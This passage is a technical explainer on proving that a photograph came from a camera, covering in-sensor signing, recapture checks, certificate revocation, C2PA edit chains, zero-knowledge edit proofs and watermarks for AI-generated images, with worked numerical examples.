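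Signing inside the sensor, as in Apple's Reference Image system, is a stronger defence. Software that controls the phone could delete a picture, but it could not replace the pixels without invalidating the signature. The easiest remaining way to give such a sensor false input is through the lens.

### A photograph of a picture

A recapture, such as a photograph of a screen or a print, gets a valid signature because the sensor recorded real light. Apple's promise that a reference image accurately reflects what the sensor captured therefore also holds for a recapture. Developers raised this objection soon after Apple's announcement, according to InfoQ.

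Better cryptography can't exclude recapture, because a signature is computed from pixel values, and a street and a good enough picture of that street can produce the same values. To tell them apart, the camera has to measure something else about the scene, such as its depth, or someone has to look for traces of the screen in the pixels.

The sensor fingerprint can't reveal a recapture either, because the camera did take the picture. The triangle test doesn't help, because it detects copied fingerprints and no fingerprint was copied.

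The heise column replies that photographing a monitor is not enough to fool people, because signed data can also record who took a picture, where and when. Few people will believe an unknown man in a small German town who publishes a photo of the US president taken from his monitor, while an agency photographer outside the White House is far more credible from the start. This argument is good for professional news pictures but much weaker for an unknown witness with a phone, who may be the only source of pictures from a remote place. Apple's system deliberately hides who took a reference image, and Gregory notes that it does not rely on location data, so of these three details its viewers have only the time.

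A narrow capture window can still be evidence against an improvised recapture, though not against a planned one. Suppose an explosion happens at 14:02 and a reference image of it has a capture window from 14:00 to 14:08. A forger who heard about the explosion at 15:00 could not have made that picture, because the window had already closed. He would have needed a matching image ready within six minutes of the event, or to have known about it in advance. If the phone was offline and the window covers three days, the time rules out very little.

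### Sony's check for depth

Sony sells a check for recapture. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, the camera records information as it takes the picture that helps verify that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image on a screen. The photographer uploads the signed picture, and Sony issues a report with a web address that anyone can open. In December 2026, the signing licence for individual photographers cost $24.99 a year and covered still pictures but not video.

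The page does not explain the measurement. The heise column mentions that C2PA cameras often store autofocus data about the depth of the things in a picture, and this is a likely basis. Many autofocus systems compare the view through one side of the lens with the view through the other. Near and far objects shift by different amounts between the two views, much as they do between a person's two eyes. The difference in shift on the sensor is approximately

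$$\text{shift} = b f\left(\frac{1}{d_{\text{near}}} - \frac{1}{d_{\text{far}}}\right)$$

where $b$ is the distance between the two viewpoints, $f$ is the focal length, and the two $d$ are the distances to the objects. A 50 mm lens at a medium aperture of f/4 gives viewpoints about 5 mm apart. With pixels 0.006 mm wide, typical of a 24-megapixel full-frame camera, the shifts are:

| What the camera photographs | Difference in shift, in pixels |
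|---|---|
| A person at 2 m, a wall at 5 m | 12.5 |
| A street, from 10 m to 50 m | 3.3 |
| A crowd at 100 m, a building at 300 m | 0.3 |
| A ridge at 2 km, mountains at 10 km | 0.02 |
| A screen facing the camera | 0 |
| A tilted screen, its edges at 1 m and 1.05 m | 2 |

If the check works this way, it should be reliable for a person in a room and useless for distant mountains, which are as flat as a poster by this measure. A longer lens helps. With a 400 mm lens at the same aperture, both the focal length and the distance between viewpoints are eight times larger, so the crowd's shift rises to about 18 pixels. The tilted screen gives nearly as much shift as some street scenes, so the check has to test whether all the depths lie on one flat surface, not just whether they differ.

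Genuine photographs of paintings, documents and posters would fail a depth check too, and so might an aerial view. A failure is therefore weak evidence of forgery unless the picture is supposed to show something with depth. To judge how strongly a pass counts against recapture, a viewer would need the share of photographed screens that pass and the share of real scenes that fail. Sony gives neither in its description of the check. With invented pass rates of 95% for real scenes and 2% for photographed screens, a pass would have a likelihood ratio of about 48 against recapture, which is "more probable" on the Dutch scale.

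Sony states that its report verifies how a photo was created, not whether a claim about it is true. A scene staged with actors would correctly pass the depth check, since the actors are three-dimensional. Photographers also choose much of what a report displays, so a reader should check that it includes the line about a three-dimensional subject.

### Apple's check of the raw data

Apple's servers score each picture's raw data with a neural network. Gregory adds that Apple keeps a running score for each sensor. If a series of pictures drifts too far from what the sensor should produce, Apple can revoke all of them.

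Apple designed the scoring to catch data that did not come from one of its sensors. A photograph of a screen does come from an Apple sensor and has the expected noise pattern, so it should pass unless the network has also learned to recognize screens. Apple does not say in its technical account whether it has. Gregory notes that other capture apps have checked for recaptured screens for some time. Apple would be well placed to do this too, because raw data keep fine detail that a phone's usual noise reduction and compression would remove.

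Because the network is secret, outsiders can't easily measure its error rates. Even a very accurate check would make many mistakes at Apple's scale. If people developed ten million reference images and 100 of them were recaptures, a check that caught 90% of recaptures and wrongly flagged one genuine picture in 10,000 would flag 90 recaptures and about 1,000 genuine pictures. Only about 8% of the flagged pictures would be recaptures.

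A running score for each sensor reduces this problem, because evidence from a repeat forger's pictures accumulates, while an honest owner's rare false alarms usually do not. It does not help against someone who forges only one picture. It could also be unfair to an honest owner whose pictures are consistently unusual, for example because the sensor is damaged or the owner's job involves photographing screens.

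### Traces of a screen in the pixels

An examiner who has only the file can look for signs that the camera photographed a screen. The best known is moiré, the wavy bands that appear when one fine grid is viewed through another. A 4K television has 3,840 columns of pixels. If it exactly fills a picture 4,032 pixels wide, the two grids move in and out of alignment 192 times across the frame, producing bands 21 pixels wide. Other signs are reflections on the glass, a limited range of brightness, and compression marks from the original picture beneath those of the new one.

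Each of these signs can lead to both missed detections and false alarms. The bands may be too faint to measure, and a woven jacket or a tiled façade can produce them in an ordinary photograph. Shrinking a picture for the web blurs the bands and weakens the sensor's noise pattern.

An error rate for such a test holds only for the screens, cameras and file sizes in the experiment. A detector that did well on cheap laptop screens could do much worse on the large, high-quality televisions that fooled the students in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. A newsroom relying on such a detector would want it tested on the best screens a forger could plausibly buy, with the same camera model and file size as the pictures it receives.

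### Revoking a certificate, a sensor or a picture

These checks will sometimes miss a forgery, so a signing system also needs a way to withdraw a signature it should not have given. Nikon withdrew every certificate. Apple's system can revoke either a single photo or all photos from one sensor.

The best choice depends on how many devices have the fault. In this example, a maker has 1,000 cameras in use, each of which has signed 500 genuine pictures. One owner has also signed three forgeries, and somebody has noticed one of them. The last column adds ten other owners who have each signed three unnoticed forgeries.

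| What the maker revokes | Genuine pictures that lose their proof | Forgeries still valid, one forger | Forgeries still valid, eleven forgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All certificates | 500,000 | 0 | 0 |
| The one camera's certificate, or its sensor | 500 | 0 | 30 |
| The one picture | 0 | 2 | 32 |

Revoking a single picture works well when somebody has photographed a screen once with a sound camera. Revoking a sensor suits a device that an attacker has tampered with, and most of the genuine pictures this invalidates are the attacker's own. Neither would have been enough for Nikon, because every Z6III with the new firmware had the flaw and the company could not know who had exploited it.

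A maker can revoke one device only if it knows which pictures came from that device. Google's Pixel 10 uses a different certificate for each picture, so revoking one certificate invalidates only one picture's signature. To revoke all of a compromised phone's certificates, the issuer would need a record of which ones went to it, and anyone who obtained that record could link the owner's pictures. Apple accepts a similar privacy risk by collecting sensor identifiers.

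A maker that can revoke false pictures can also revoke genuine ones, by mistake or under pressure from a government. A photographer would need the digital negative to contest Apple's decision, so keeping it protects against Apple's errors as well as against sceptics.

Revocation also works only if the software that displays a picture checks for it. Apple can currently build this check into its own operating systems, because people can view reference images only on devices that run them. According to Gregory, Apple has promised that other companies' software will be able to display reference images too. Each of those programs will have to check Apple's list of revoked pictures and sensors, or it will repeat what the validators did with Nikon's certificates. A newspaper that has already verified a picture has to verify it again to find out whether the maker has since revoked it.

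## Keeping proof of capture after editing and sharing

Readers rarely see a news photograph as the camera signed it. Suppose a photographer uses a signing camera to take a 6,000 by 4,000 pixel picture of a flooded street. Her editor crops it to 4,000 by 3,000 and brightens it, the newspaper's website shrinks it to 1,200 by 900, and a reader posts it on a social platform, which compresses it again. None of them intends to deceive, and every version shows the same flood. The premise of attachment requires the proof of capture to survive all these changes.

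### Why the signature fails at the first edit

The camera signs a hash of the picture, and changing one pixel alters that hash as completely as replacing a whole street. A failed check therefore shows that something changed, but not how much. Cryptographers design hashes this way because if similar pictures had similar hashes, a forger could adjust an altered picture little by little until its hash matched.

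The sensor's noise pattern fades gradually. The table follows the flood picture, using the strengths from the earlier worked example (one grey level for the pattern and five for other noise). It assumes the examiner finds the right crop and size, and that the platform's compression removes two thirds of the remaining pattern.

| Version of the flood picture | Camera's signature | Expected PCE |
|---|---|---|
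| Straight from the camera, 24 megapixels | Valid | 923,000 |
| Cropped to 12 megapixels | Fails | 462,000 |
| Brightened | Fails | about 462,000 |
| Shrunk to 1,200 by 900 pixels | Fails | 3,900 |
| Compressed by the platform | Fails | 430 |

Even the last copy scores about seven times the usual threshold, so an examiner could still use the pattern to link the picture to its camera, but only if they have the camera.

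The signature can fail even when nobody edits the picture. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that converting a file to another format invalidates the hash, although the picture looks the same. Golaszewski and colleagues note that the check can also miss changes, because C2PA's hash skips an "exclusion range" of positions in the file. They want validators to detect a change to any part of the file, including ordinary metadata.

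### Signing again after each edit

C2PA preserves proof of capture mainly by having the editing software sign too. The editor's program crops and brightens the flood picture, writes a new manifest that lists these edits and refers to the camera's manifest, and signs it with its own key. The website's software does the same when it shrinks the picture, so the published file contains three manifests.

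C2PA calls the latest manifest the active manifest. Only its hash can be checked against the file, because the earlier hashes were computed from pixels that the file no longer contains. A reader can verify that the camera signed some picture and that the editing program signed a statement about how the next version came from it, but has to trust the program that the statement is true. Someone who had taken over the program could paste a body into the water and sign a record that mentions only a crop. The camera's manifest would still be there, and the reader's software would accept the chain.

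Greiner, Mowery and Soni (2026), in *HyperVerITAS*, object that this makes the reader trust every editing tool along the way. Each tool has to keep a signing key secret, which they consider difficult or impossible to enforce for consumer and open-source software. The risk also grows with each signer. If each of three signers is compromised for one picture in 1,000, about three chains in 1,000 contain a compromised signature.

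An attacker can also replace the manifests with new ones containing altered statements, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* describes. He must sign them with his own key, so a reader who checks who signed, not just whether the signature is valid, may notice.

### Newsrooms that keep the chain

Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* describes prototypes that the Stanford-based lab developed with partners including Canon and Reuters. Earlier systems paired a camera with a phone, and in conflict zones the Wi-Fi connection failed and the batteries ran down. The prototype's firmware instead signs the image inside the camera. It hashes the pixels together with the camera's metadata, signs the hash with a factory-installed key, and writes the signature into the JPEG.

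The newsroom's picture archive then notifies a Starling Lab server of every edit, including new captions and Photoshop adjustments. The server adds an entry to the C2PA manifest and records it on Hedera, a public ledger. Someone who breaks into the newsroom a month later can't change the flood picture's history undetected, because the ledger still has the old entries. The ledger can't detect an entry that was false when the server made it.

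Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, launched a beta version of a similar chain for photographs on its website in July 2026, according to CEETV's *Suspilne launches beta version of C2PA content authenticity verification technology* (2026). A grant from BBC Media Action paid for two cameras that sign their pictures and for services that transfer and process the pictures securely. Readers can open a "cr" mark to see who published a picture and what changed, and a second certificate identifies the broadcaster. Suspilne plans to add audio and video.

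With only two signing cameras, the broadcaster presumably adds the first signature to most of its photographs in the newsroom. Suspilne also lists archive and children's programmes among the content that the technology distinguishes from synthetic material. The mark is therefore evidence that the broadcaster published an item, and readers have to open the record to find out whether a camera signed it. They also need to open it because, as Young and colleagues warn, anyone can paste the icon onto a picture that has no credentials.

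France Télévisions signs its finished news bulletins. IPTC calls it the first news provider to do this routinely for its daily output, and the lunchtime and evening programmes appear on a page of certified bulletins. Signing protects viewers against doctored copies of a bulletin, but it doesn't prove how the footage in the bulletin was made. For that, viewers rely on the broadcaster's journalists.

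The provenance chain still has gaps inside most broadcasters. *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (小寺, 2026), a column for the Japanese site ITmedia, reports on a summit about media provenance held in Tokyo in October. Adobe Premiere supports C2PA, but the specialist programs newsrooms use to cut news footage do not, and archive systems, video servers and encoders need to support it too. The column recommends, among other things, measuring what share of credentials survives a newsroom's own workflow. If each of five systems preserved the record for 90% of files, only 59% of files would still have it after all five.

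### What platforms do with the record

Once a reader posts the flood picture, the newsroom no longer controls it. C2PA states that its standard offers no protection against someone removing the manifest altogether.

On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026, *Drowning in AI Slop*) tested whether four platforms label AI-generated content. They used ten popular tools to generate 17 images and videos of a person walking down a street, and found machine-readable signs of AI generation in 15 of them. They posted the files publicly from an empty account and checked for an AI label after 24 hours. They also summarise a test from earlier in 2026, in which the publication Indicator uploaded content from Meta's, Google's and OpenAI's models.

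| Platform | Labelled in September 2026 | Labelled in Indicator's test |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 14% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | about 50% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | about a third |
| X | 7 of 17 | not included |

The rise on Instagram is large enough that it is probably real, but the two tests used different files. In a June 2025 survey of top search results, the research group AI Forensics found labels on about half of the AI content on TikTok and less than a quarter of it on Instagram. Most of those labels came from the people who posted the content, so they are weak evidence of what the platforms detected.

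All three studies concern generated content. None tested whether platforms keep or display a signed photograph's proof of capture after upload, which is what the photographer needs to know. A platform can read a credential, add its own label and then discard the credential.

The closest evidence comes from a second step in the September test, in which Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts wherever the platform allowed it and checked the files again. Most of the original signals were gone. The exceptions were those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could still find. TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file, both as metadata and as a Content Credential, and some YouTube downloads also contained credentials. The researchers give no count for each platform, and they could download only images from X.

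The flood picture would therefore probably lose all three manifests. Platforms have some reason to improve. TikTok, for example, has joined C2PA's steering committee, as The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reported in July. YouTube's "Captured with a camera" label shows that a platform can display proof of capture when it chooses to.

### Finding a lost record

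If the newspaper keeps a copy of the manifest on a server, a viewer with the stripped picture needs only a link back to that copy. C2PA calls such a link a soft binding, as opposed to the exact hash, and there are two common kinds.

Before publishing the picture, the newspaper can hide a watermark in it that contains an identifier pointing to the stored manifest. Watermarks survive much more processing than metadata does. Young and colleagues consider the best ones reliable for information that isn't critical to security, including a pointer to Content Credentials.

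The newspaper can instead compute a perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when the picture changes slightly. One simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of 9 by 8 grey cells and records whether each cell is brighter than its neighbour on the right, which gives 64 bits. Brightening or compressing the flood picture leaves almost all of these comparisons unchanged. Cropping changes many of them, so the newspaper should store the hashes of both the original and the published version.

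Suppose the server accepts a stored picture as a match if no more than 10 of the 64 bits differ. If the bits of unrelated pictures were random, a pair would match about once in 100 million comparisons, so a search of a billion pictures would return about ten wrong records. Real pictures produce more false matches than random bits would, because many of them have a bright sky above a dark ground.

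Deliberate forgery is a bigger problem than coincidence. Someone could change the name on a street sign in the published flood picture. The sign is much smaller than one grid cell, which covers about 133 by 112 pixels, so the code probably wouldn't change. A platform that automatically displayed the matching record would then attach the newspaper's genuine manifest to the altered picture. A watermark has the same weakness because it usually survives a small edit, which is also what makes it useful.

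A soft binding can therefore help a viewer find a picture's record, but it can't show that the picture she is viewing is the one in the record. She also has to trust whoever runs the server to store the records honestly and protect her privacy. C2PA warns that when a viewer's software fetches a remote manifest, the host can learn her internet address and which picture she was looking at. In a country that prosecutes people for viewing certain material, that could put her in danger.

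### Comparing the picture with its signed original

A viewer who follows the link may find the signed original and can then check the altered sign herself. Software can do this more thoroughly by finding the published crop within the original, applying the same brightening and shrinking, and subtracting one picture from the other. If nobody made any other change, the difference is a few grey levels of compression error spread over the frame, whereas a pasted car would leave a car-shaped difference.

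With this approach, the viewer relies only on the camera's signature for the original, without having to trust anyone about the edits, so the editing programs don't need to be secure.

Apple's reference image works this way. The iPhone keeps an ordinary, editable photo beside it, and Gregory explains that the owner can switch between the two and still see in the reference image anything she erased from the ordinary photo. The ordinary photo goes through much more processing, so the two will differ somewhat in texture and tone even if she edits nothing. An automatic subtraction would therefore show more differences unrelated to editing than it would for the newspaper's picture, but a missing person would still be obvious.

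However, somebody has to show the original. The editor may have cropped the flood picture because a woman at the left edge had asked not to appear, or blurred a child's face. The newspaper can keep the original and show it only to a court or another newsroom, but then the public has to trust whoever made the comparison.

A croppable signature is a lighter method that handles only cropping. It lets a viewer verify what remains of a picture after a crop without needing the part that was removed. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) proposes one for JPEG files. With this method, the flood picture would still verify after the crop, but not after the editor brightened it.

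### Proving the edits without showing the original

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. In this case, the newspaper wants to prove that it has a picture that a trusted camera signed, and that a stated edit turns it into exactly the published picture. Greiner and colleagues write the two conditions as

$$I_T = T(I) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Vrfy}(vk, I, \sigma) = 1$$

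The reader sees the published picture $I_T$, the edit $T$ and the camera's public key $vk$. The original $I$ and its signature $\sigma$ stay secret. ($\text{Vrfy}$ is the ordinary signature check, and 1 means that the signature is valid.)

The newspaper's software first expresses the edit as equations. Cropping is easy, since every published pixel equals one particular original pixel. Whiting out a face sets some pixels to 255. Turning a picture grey makes each new value a weighted sum of three old ones plus a small rounding error. All of these have the form

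$$I_T = A I + e$$

where $A$ is a table of weights and $e$ holds constants or rounding errors. Two such edits in a row have the same form again, so one proof can cover both.

The software can't send the reader these equations with the numbers filled in, because the numbers contain the original. Instead, it encodes the numbers as polynomials and publishes short codes that commit it to them. It then has to show that the equations hold at a random point chosen after the codes are published. Two different polynomials of degree 100 million can agree at no more than 100 million points, so if the random point comes from a range of about $10^{38}$ numbers, a false calculation passes with a probability of about one in $10^{30}$. Random masking keeps the revealed values from disclosing anything about the original.

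VerITAS, an earlier system, publishes the rounding errors from greyscale conversion. Greiner and colleagues warn that someone could use these errors to reconstruct the original image with high fidelity. Their system keeps the errors secret and proves only that they are small.

Naveh and Tromer built the first system of this kind, PhotoProof, in 2016. It took a few minutes for a picture of 128 by 128 pixels. ZK-IMG (2022) handled pictures of around one megapixel. It can also hide the edited picture, so a photographer can publish a proof first, release the picture later, and show that it already existed when the proof was published. VerITAS, by Datta, Chen and Boneh, reached 30 megapixels, but it needed up to 15 minutes on a server and 75 to 120 gigabytes of memory.

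HyperVerITAS, published in 2026, can do this on a laptop. Greiner and colleagues compared it with three other systems on a MacBook with 36 gigabytes of memory, cropping away half of a picture each time. The results below are for 33 megapixels and exclude VerITAS, which ran out of memory above four megapixels.

| System | Making the proof | Memory | Checking the proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
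| HyperVerITAS (fastest version) | 6.7 minutes | 27 GB | 63 seconds | 363 MB |
| TilesProof-MT | 30 minutes | 3 GB | 5 minutes | 129 KB |
| VIMz | 1 hour 52 minutes | 9 GB | 0.5 seconds | 11 KB |

The system that creates proofs fastest is the worst one for a newspaper. Its proof is more than three times the size of the uncompressed original, itself about 100 megabytes. If 100,000 readers checked the flood picture, their devices would spend a total of about 1,750 hours on it. VIMz takes the newsroom's computer nearly two hours to create a proof, but each reader can then check it in half a second. That could be acceptable for a few important pictures a day, though not for breaking news. Another version of HyperVerITAS has proofs of about 55 kilobytes, but it stopped at eight megapixels and its proofs took about 50 seconds to check.

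Proving facts about SHA-256, the usual hash, is far too slow for a whole photograph, so VerITAS and HyperVerITAS assume that the camera uses a special hash built from simple sums. Greiner and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect manufacturers to provide this, but photographers can't use these proofs with cameras that sign only SHA-256 hashes.

The prototype handles cropping and conversion to grey. Brightening and shrinking should also be possible because, like conversion to grey, they are weighted sums with rounding. But the proof, like the signature it replaces, covers only exact pixels, so the newspaper's proof no longer applies once the platform recompresses the flood picture. The platform would have to make its own proof, or keep the newspaper's file and proof for viewers who ask.

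Succinct, a company that develops zero-knowledge software, makes ZCAM, a toolkit for camera apps. The editing program Capture One can export a ZCAM photo with its capture manifest intact and a new manifest describing the changes, but the photo's signature and zero-knowledge proof then fail because they apply to the original photo's hash. The company is still investigating proofs that cover a chain of edits.

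The same technique can protect the rest of the record. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) applies it to C2PA metadata, first demonstrating a proof that a camera was within a given distance of a public landmark without revealing the exact coordinates. The photographer could show that she was in the flooded town without disclosing whose balcony she stood on.

With such a proof, a reader no longer has to trust the editor's software, but she still has to accept the list of permitted edits. Every such list includes cropping, so the proof for a photo of a flooded street would still be valid if the editor had cropped out a film crew pumping the water in.

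## Proving capture compared with marking generated images

AI companies can watermark the images that their generators make. This looks easier than proving that a camera took a picture, since a handful of companies run the most popular generators, while cameras are everywhere. But a forger faces very different tasks under the two systems, and so does an honest person whose picture has neither kind of mark.

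### How a generator's watermark works

The simplest watermark is an artificial sensor fingerprint, a faint random pattern that a company keeps secret and adds to every image its generator makes. The company's detector then correlates a questioned picture with the pattern, as an examiner does with a camera's PRNU. Such a mark shares a weakness with the real fingerprint. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reject and Report* that an adversary can recover a fixed pattern by averaging many marked images.

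Google DeepMind's SynthID uses a pair of neural networks instead. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe an encoder that takes a finished image and returns a nearly identical one containing the mark, and a decoder that judges whether a picture contains it. The basic training problem is

$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))), +1) + \ell(g(\tau(x)), -1)\right] \quad \text{with} \quad d(x, f(x)) \le \epsilon$$

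where $f$ is the encoder, $g$ the decoder, and $\ell$ a penalty for a wrong answer. The part with $f(x)$ penalises missed marks, and the part without it penalises false alarms. The condition on the right limits how much the mark may change the picture. Between the two networks, the training procedure alters the picture at random ($\tau$), for instance by compressing or cropping it, so the networks learn a mark that withstands such changes.

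A more visible mark would be sturdier and could carry more information, such as which generator made the image. Google's engineers compared marked and unmarked copies side by side, aiming for a mark faint enough that they could pick out the marked copy only about half the time.

Other schemes put the mark into the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. A secret key determines that noise, which still looks random to anyone without the key. The detector runs the model backwards to estimate a picture's starting noise, then checks the estimate against the key.

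OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). On 6 October, Google opened its SynthID detector to the public. The detector recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, according to Rijo's *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (2026). Apple is to follow, according to Simons's *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (2026). Google states on the detector's front page that it "is not a general AI detector".

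A positive result means that a SynthID model probably generated or edited the file. This is strong evidence that AI was used, but weak evidence that no sensor captured any of the image, because a photograph with one AI-edited corner may also test positive.

In Google's own tests, which Rijo cites, a version of SynthID for partner companies detected 99.72% of marks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, so a detected mark has a likelihood ratio of about 1,000. Google has published no rates for the public detector. People run about a million checks a day with Google's tools. If half were of ordinary photographs, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce 500 false alarms a day.

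### What a forger has to do

A forger who wants to pass off a generated image as a photograph has to remove its watermark or use a generator that adds none. If people expect photographs to be signed, the forger has to produce a valid signature. This is usually harder than removing a watermark because it requires a secret key or a device that will sign the image.

But forgers also have the opposite motive. A politician photographed taking a bribe would like the picture to look generated.

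| Aim | If people look for watermarks | If people look for signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Pass off a generated image as a photograph | Remove the mark or avoid it | Obtain a false signature |
| Make a photograph look generated | Add a mark | Strip the signature |

Signatures protect well against fakes, but stripping one takes no skill, since ordinary uploads often do it by accident. Genuine photographs are therefore at risk if people treat a missing signature as a sign of forgery.

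The two systems also differ in what happens when somebody doesn't cooperate. A single good generator that doesn't watermark its images lets every forger evade marking, and people can run openly available models with the marking step removed. A camera that doesn't sign its images doesn't help forgers, but its owner's pictures lack proof of capture.

### What a missing mark is worth

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pictures, 600 are photographs and 400 are generated. If 5% of the photographs have a valid signature and 70% of the generated images have a readable watermark, the marks identify 30 photographs and 280 generated images. Of the 690 unmarked pictures, 120 are generated, so an unmarked picture has a 17% probability of being generated.

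Before anyone looked for marks, the probability was 40%. The missing marks lowered it because most generated images have one and most photographs don't.

If 90% of the photographs are signed, only 60 are unmarked, alongside the same 120 generated images, and the probability that an unmarked image is generated rises to 67%. An unsigned photograph is then four times as suspicious as before, only because other people have bought cameras that sign their photographs.

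The table repeats the calculation for other watermark shares.

| Generated images with a readable watermark | Unmarked picture is generated, 5% of photographs signed | Unmarked picture is generated, 90% signed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3% | 25% |
| 70% | 17% | 67% |
| None | 41% | 87% |

If $w$ is the share of generated images with a watermark and $s$ the share of photographs with a signature, a picture with neither has a likelihood ratio of

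$$\frac{1 - w}{1 - s}$$

in favour of being generated. When the two shares are equal, the missing marks tell a viewer nothing.

The bottom row applies to deliberate deception, since a careful forger will choose a generator that adds no mark. The 17% in the middle row describes a different population, so a viewer would be wrong to apply it to a suspicious political picture. OpenAI sensibly draws no definite conclusion when its public checking tool finds no signal.

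### Evidence on removing and forging watermarks

Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, tested 32 watermarking methods against 34 ways of damaging a mark. No method survived them all, but many recent ones survived moderate compression, blur and small crops, the changes a picture normally undergoes online. Rotation by anything other than a right angle defeated many otherwise sturdy marks. Passing the picture through another image model did the most damage, because newly generated content replaced most of the signal. Marks built into the starting noise generally withstood this better than marks added after generation, such as SynthID's.

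SynthID itself has had little public testing of this sort. *MarkNull* (2026) reports defeating it in a trial on 20 images from a Google generator, using Google's Gemini to judge whether the mark remained. That sample is enough to show that removal is possible but too small to give a reliable success rate. Gowal and colleagues had already written that perfect security is impossible and that they aimed to make attacks difficult and expensive.

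*Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) found that current watermark removal tools consistently leave a separate detectable signal, so a forger may only replace one detectable mark with another. In *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026), the detectors for four watermarks nearly always gave cleaned images lower scores than images that had never carried a mark (an AUC below 0.1). An unusually low score could therefore be a clue, but it would show only that somebody had processed the picture, and AI enhancement of a genuine photograph might have a similar effect.

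Wang and colleagues explain that a forger needs only one marked image and his own image model to transfer a watermark in the starting noise to a real photograph. The detector will then attribute the photograph to the generator. In their tests, the best earlier defence still accepted up to 55% of such forgeries.

Their own scheme, Tripwire-WM, stores a coded summary of what the image shows in a part of the starting noise that the watermark doesn't use. If a mark from a picture of a cat turns up on a photograph of a street, the summary doesn't match the picture, and the detector reports a forgery instead of finding no valid mark. It reported every mark transferred to an existing picture as a forgery and accepted at least 99% of genuine marked images. These results assume that the forger can't query the detector, so they may not apply to a public website like Google's.

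Someone who wants to discredit a photograph may not need any of this, because the trivial AI edit that Young and colleagues describe may also add a genuine watermark.

### The limit on tests that see only pixels

If a generated image has no mark, a viewer without other records can judge it only by its pixels. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WildFakeToolBench*, turned advice from public websites into 156 ordinary image-processing tools and applied them to 105 generated images. The best single tool against each of six detectors made it miss between 25% and 100% of the images it had originally caught. These figures favour the forger because a tool counted as successful if any one of its five settings worked. The average tool succeeded between 3% and 23% of the time.

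Examiners can also look for the unintended traces that a generator leaves, which, like a sensor fingerprint, have no secret key. In *Smudged Fingerprints*, Yao and Juarez (2026) tested 14 ways of reading such traces. Attackers who knew the method often removed the traces in more than 80% of cases, and those who didn't still removed them in more than 50%. Making an image appear to come from a different generator was harder.

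Yao (2026), in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, proves a limit that applies to every detector of this kind, including future ones that might resist all these attacks.

Suppose that a test gives each picture a score between 0 and 1 for being a real photograph. Its robust gap is the average score of real photographs minus the highest average score that a forger can achieve by editing generated images. Yao shows that the best possible gap is

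$$\max_{\text{tests}} \text{gap} = \min_{Q}\ \text{TV}(P, Q), \qquad \text{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

$P$ gives the probability of each possible picture $x$ among real photographs. $Q$ gives the same for generated images after a permitted edit, and the minimum is over all permitted edits. TV is the total-variation distance, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no pictures in common. The formula halves the sum because a distribution that gives some pictures more probability must give others less, so the sum counts every difference twice.

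A world with only three types of picture shows how this works.

| Type of picture | Photographs | Generated, before editing | Generated, after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like sensor output | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| An edit can make it look so | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| No edit can make it look so | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Before editing, the distance is half of 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.3, or 0.7. The best test accepts sensor-like pictures, which make up 90% of photographs and 20% of generated images. The forger then edits as many generated images as possible into the sensor-like type, which raises its share among them to 60%. The distance falls to half of 0.3 + 0 + 0.3, or 0.3, and the likelihood ratio of a sensor-like result falls from 4.5 to 1.5.

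Now let the generated shares be 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The distance before editing is again 0.7, so a detector would do as well on unedited images as in the first case. After editing, the shares are 0.9, 0 and 0.1, the same as those of the photographs. The distance is then 0, so no test of the pixels can do better than guessing. A newsroom therefore can't tell from a detector's accuracy on unedited images which of the two cases it faces.

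Half of the proof is simple. If the test's designer knew how the forger would edit, the best test would accept every type that is more common among photographs than among the forger's images, and its gap would equal the distance. But she has to choose a test before the forger chooses his edits. Yao uses a theorem by Maurice Sion to show that going first does not put her at a disadvantage here, because the test can give intermediate scores and the forger can mix his edits at random.

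The theorem doesn't give the distance for real pictures, and nobody has measured it. Yao checked the equation by direct calculation only on toy images of six black-or-white pixels. The distance also depends on which edits are allowed. A forger who may change every pixel can turn any generated image into any photograph, but the result would no longer show what he wanted people to believe. The relevant edits keep the content and change the traces, and the distance under those edits should shrink as generators improve.

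A working detector can also fail well before it reaches the limit. In Yao's experiments, attackers learned to imitate a detector from its published scores, then edited images until it misjudged them. With changes of at most two grey levels out of 255, they made every generated image they attacked pass as real and every real photograph pass as generated. Retraining raised the detector's accuracy from 52% to 87% but barely reduced the attacks' success. When the detector gave only yes-or-no answers and could decline to answer, the attacks worked in 0% to 9% of cases across three detectors, even with larger changes. Google's public portal already bars bulk checks by software and tells users only whether an image has a mark.

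### Why a secret key changes the result

Yao leaves signatures out of the theorem because they need a separate analysis of what an attacker can do. Suppose we add a fourth type to the three-type example, files with a valid signature, and 90% of photographs belong to it. A forger can't give a generated image a valid signature by editing its pixels, because signing requires the key. A test that accepts only signed files then has a gap of 0.9, however realistic generated images become. The forger has to attack something other than the pixels, for example by stealing a key or photographing a screen.

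The protection depends on how widely signing is adopted. If 5% of photographs are signed, the same test rejects 95% of genuine pictures as well as the generated ones, so the gap between the two rejection rates is 0.05.

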